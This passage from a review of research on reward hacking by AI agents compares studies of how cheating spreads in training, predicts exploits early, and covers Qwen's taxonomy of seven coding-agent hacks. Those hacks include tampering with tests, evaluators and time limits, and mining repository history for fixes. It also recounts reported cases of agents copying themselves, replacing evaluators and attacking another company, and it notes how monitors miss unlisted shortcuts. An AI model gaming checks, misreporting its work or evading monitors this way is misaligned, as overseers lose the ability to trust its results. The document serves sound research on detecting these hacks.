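| Rewarded word | Frequency before training | Steps to reach 50% |
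|---|---|---|
| Whisper | 83.59% | 0 |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | more than 100 |

"Tuesday" had reached 47.7 percent when training stopped at step 100. At its starting frequency, the word would appear about once every five steps, with 128 responses per step, but that was enough for training to reinforce it. Prime Intellect concludes that no level of rarity is safe. That goes a little beyond the data, because every word it tested had appeared at least once. The three lowest frequencies match one, two and three appearances in 640 responses, so the ranking of those words is also uncertain.

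Besides frequency, task difficulty and instructions affected how quickly a word spread. In a separate experiment, the word "silver" took 38 steps to reach 50 percent when the writing task was nearly impossible and 77 when the model could steadily improve at it. This fits the high cheating rates on Anthropic's impossible tasks. An instruction not to write about metals made "silver" spread sooner, after 41 steps instead of 64, perhaps because it drew attention to the topic. The result held in a somewhat larger model, though each condition seems to have been run only once.

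The setting is very artificial. The model had about a billion parameters, a typical run cost 64 cents, and the "hack" was writing the single word "silver", which doesn't resemble cheating and didn't require finding a flaw in any scoring code. Searching a paused function for the reference answer, as o3 did, takes many correct steps in a row, so its frequency before training might be far too low to measure. A developer would also have to think of this hack before counting it.

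EleutherAI's *reward hacking indicators* comes closer to real coding. The researchers trained a model on 14 kinds of exploit and tried to predict, early in training, which of 10 others it would pick up. They started the model's reasoning with a few words that tended to lead to an exploit, measured how often one followed, and adjusted for how likely the model was to write those words itself. The early estimates were as much as 100,000 times too low, but ranking the cases by the trend in those estimates put all six in which the model went on to use an exploit often above the ten in which it did not.

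EleutherAI acknowledges that the prediction task behind this perfect result was too easy, and that a model could learn an exploit nobody is monitoring. Eight of the ten negative cases came from models that had never trained on exploits, and every problem included a hint on how to carry out the exploit. The method also depends on models reasoning about cheating, which they mostly didn't do at first. In one early sample of 56 exploits, 62.5 percent had no words such as "cheat" or "bypass" in the reasoning before them. The exploits looked accidental at that stage and began to look deliberate only later in training.

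### The Verification Horizon and the seven cases

*The Verification Horizon*, from Alibaba's Qwen team, has one of the most detailed taxonomies for coding agents. It lists seven behaviors that can lead to a hack and reports how often each occurred in the training runs of one Qwen model. That model passed 60.0 percent of its tasks overall.

| Behavior | What the agent does | Share of runs | Pass rate in those runs |
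|---|---|---|---|
| Visible-test overfitting | Tailors its code to tests it can see | 30.0% | 51.6% |
| Repository-history mining | Searches the project's history for the fix | 21.1% | 56.6% |
| Evaluator-aware patching | Bases the patch on how it expects the grader to work | 8.8% | 56.4% |
| Evaluation-harness tampering | Changes test settings, time limits or the environment | 8.3% | 41.5% |
| External fix lookup | Looks for information about the fix online | 7.0% | 61.7% |
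| Solution artifact retrieval | Obtains the real patch | 4.3% | 72.3% |
| Test-oracle tampering | Changes tests or expected answers | 3.7% | 47.3% |

Besides removing later commits, the team had already blocked network access for tasks that did not need it. The team interprets the low pass rates for most of the behaviors as evidence that such measures work. The rates may also be low because agents try these behaviors mainly on tasks they can't solve.

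Here is how the taxonomy applies to the seven cases in this history:

| Case | Named in the taxonomy | Outside it |
|---|---|---|
| The AI Scientist | Extending a time limit | Starting copies of itself |
| The AI CUDA Engineer | – | Returning reused memory |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Returning expected answers, editing tests | – |
| OpenAI's training run | Skipping tests | Exiting early, on a strict reading |
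| o3 | Replacing the evaluator and the timer | Reading the answer from a paused function |
| SWE-bench | Finding the fix in the history | – |
| OpenAI–Hugging Face | Seeking answers, planning around the scorer | Cooperation, sacrifice, attacking another company |

Some of these cases fit their categories only loosely. The AI Scientist's time limit was not part of a test, and the taxonomy's examples of harness tampering are changes to files, whereas o3 tampered with the harness in memory.

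Six of the seven cases happened before the taxonomy appeared in June 2026, so naming them took no foresight. The Hugging Face incident came a month later, and the taxonomy covers the ordinary cheating in it but none of what made it so serious. The taxonomy was designed for agents fixing bugs in software projects, so this gap is more a limit of scope than a mistake. But OpenAI's agents were also taking a test with a pass-or-fail score, and a developer could easily have assumed that the same list would be enough.

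The Qwen team expected its list to become incomplete. During training, a monitor penalized runs that matched known patterns. An AI reviewer regularly read a sample of runs, especially those that had set off the monitor or passed, and added any new shortcuts that recurred to the list. Across three versions of SWE-bench, the share of runs that passed with a flagged shortcut fell from 28.6 to 0.6 percent, and the share that passed without one rose from 40.2 to 60.5 percent.

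However, the same monitor supplied the measurements, so a run that used an unlisted shortcut would count as clean both in training and in the results. The figures are good evidence that the model stopped using the listed shortcuts, but they can't show whether it found others.

### Broad categories and particular hacks

A broad enough taxonomy can accommodate hacks that its authors had never seen. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) applied its categories to five hacks that another team had reported while building a benchmark called EdgeBench, and all five fit. In one, an agent used the error feedback from more than 400 submissions to reconstruct the hidden targets. In another, an agent playing the game NetHack removed the fixed random seed and tried 311 times until it got lucky. The second counts as a "harness loophole", but that label fits almost any weakness in an evaluation,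 so EdgeBench's developers would not have learned from it to limit the number of attempts.

Categories of hacks age well because they describe what went wrong in general terms. They are useful when they lead to a general defense, such as the separate sandbox that stopped most of the known exploits in Zeng and colleagues' experiment. Lists of specific hacks are better for checking that old weaknesses have not returned. *TestJack* (2026) argues that tests strengthened once, before anyone has seen an agent's work, catch only the failures their writers anticipated. Automatic detectors have the same limit, and *Reward Hacking Benchmark* acknowledges that its detection rules may miss new strategies from future models.

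Experiments with planted hacks cannot fully avoid this problem, because a person has to choose what to plant. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) describes a benchmark for testing detectors on hacks by research agents. The researchers wanted a varied set, but the agents rarely hacked when the instructions prohibited it, and the hacks they did produce covered only a few types, such as making up results or picking the luckiest random seed. The researchers therefore wrote their own taxonomy and inserted hacks from it into the records of otherwise unmodified runs. Of the 169 records in the benchmark, 128 contain these synthetic hacks and 41 contain natural ones. A detector could score well by recognizing the types in the taxonomy and still miss a type that the taxonomy omits.
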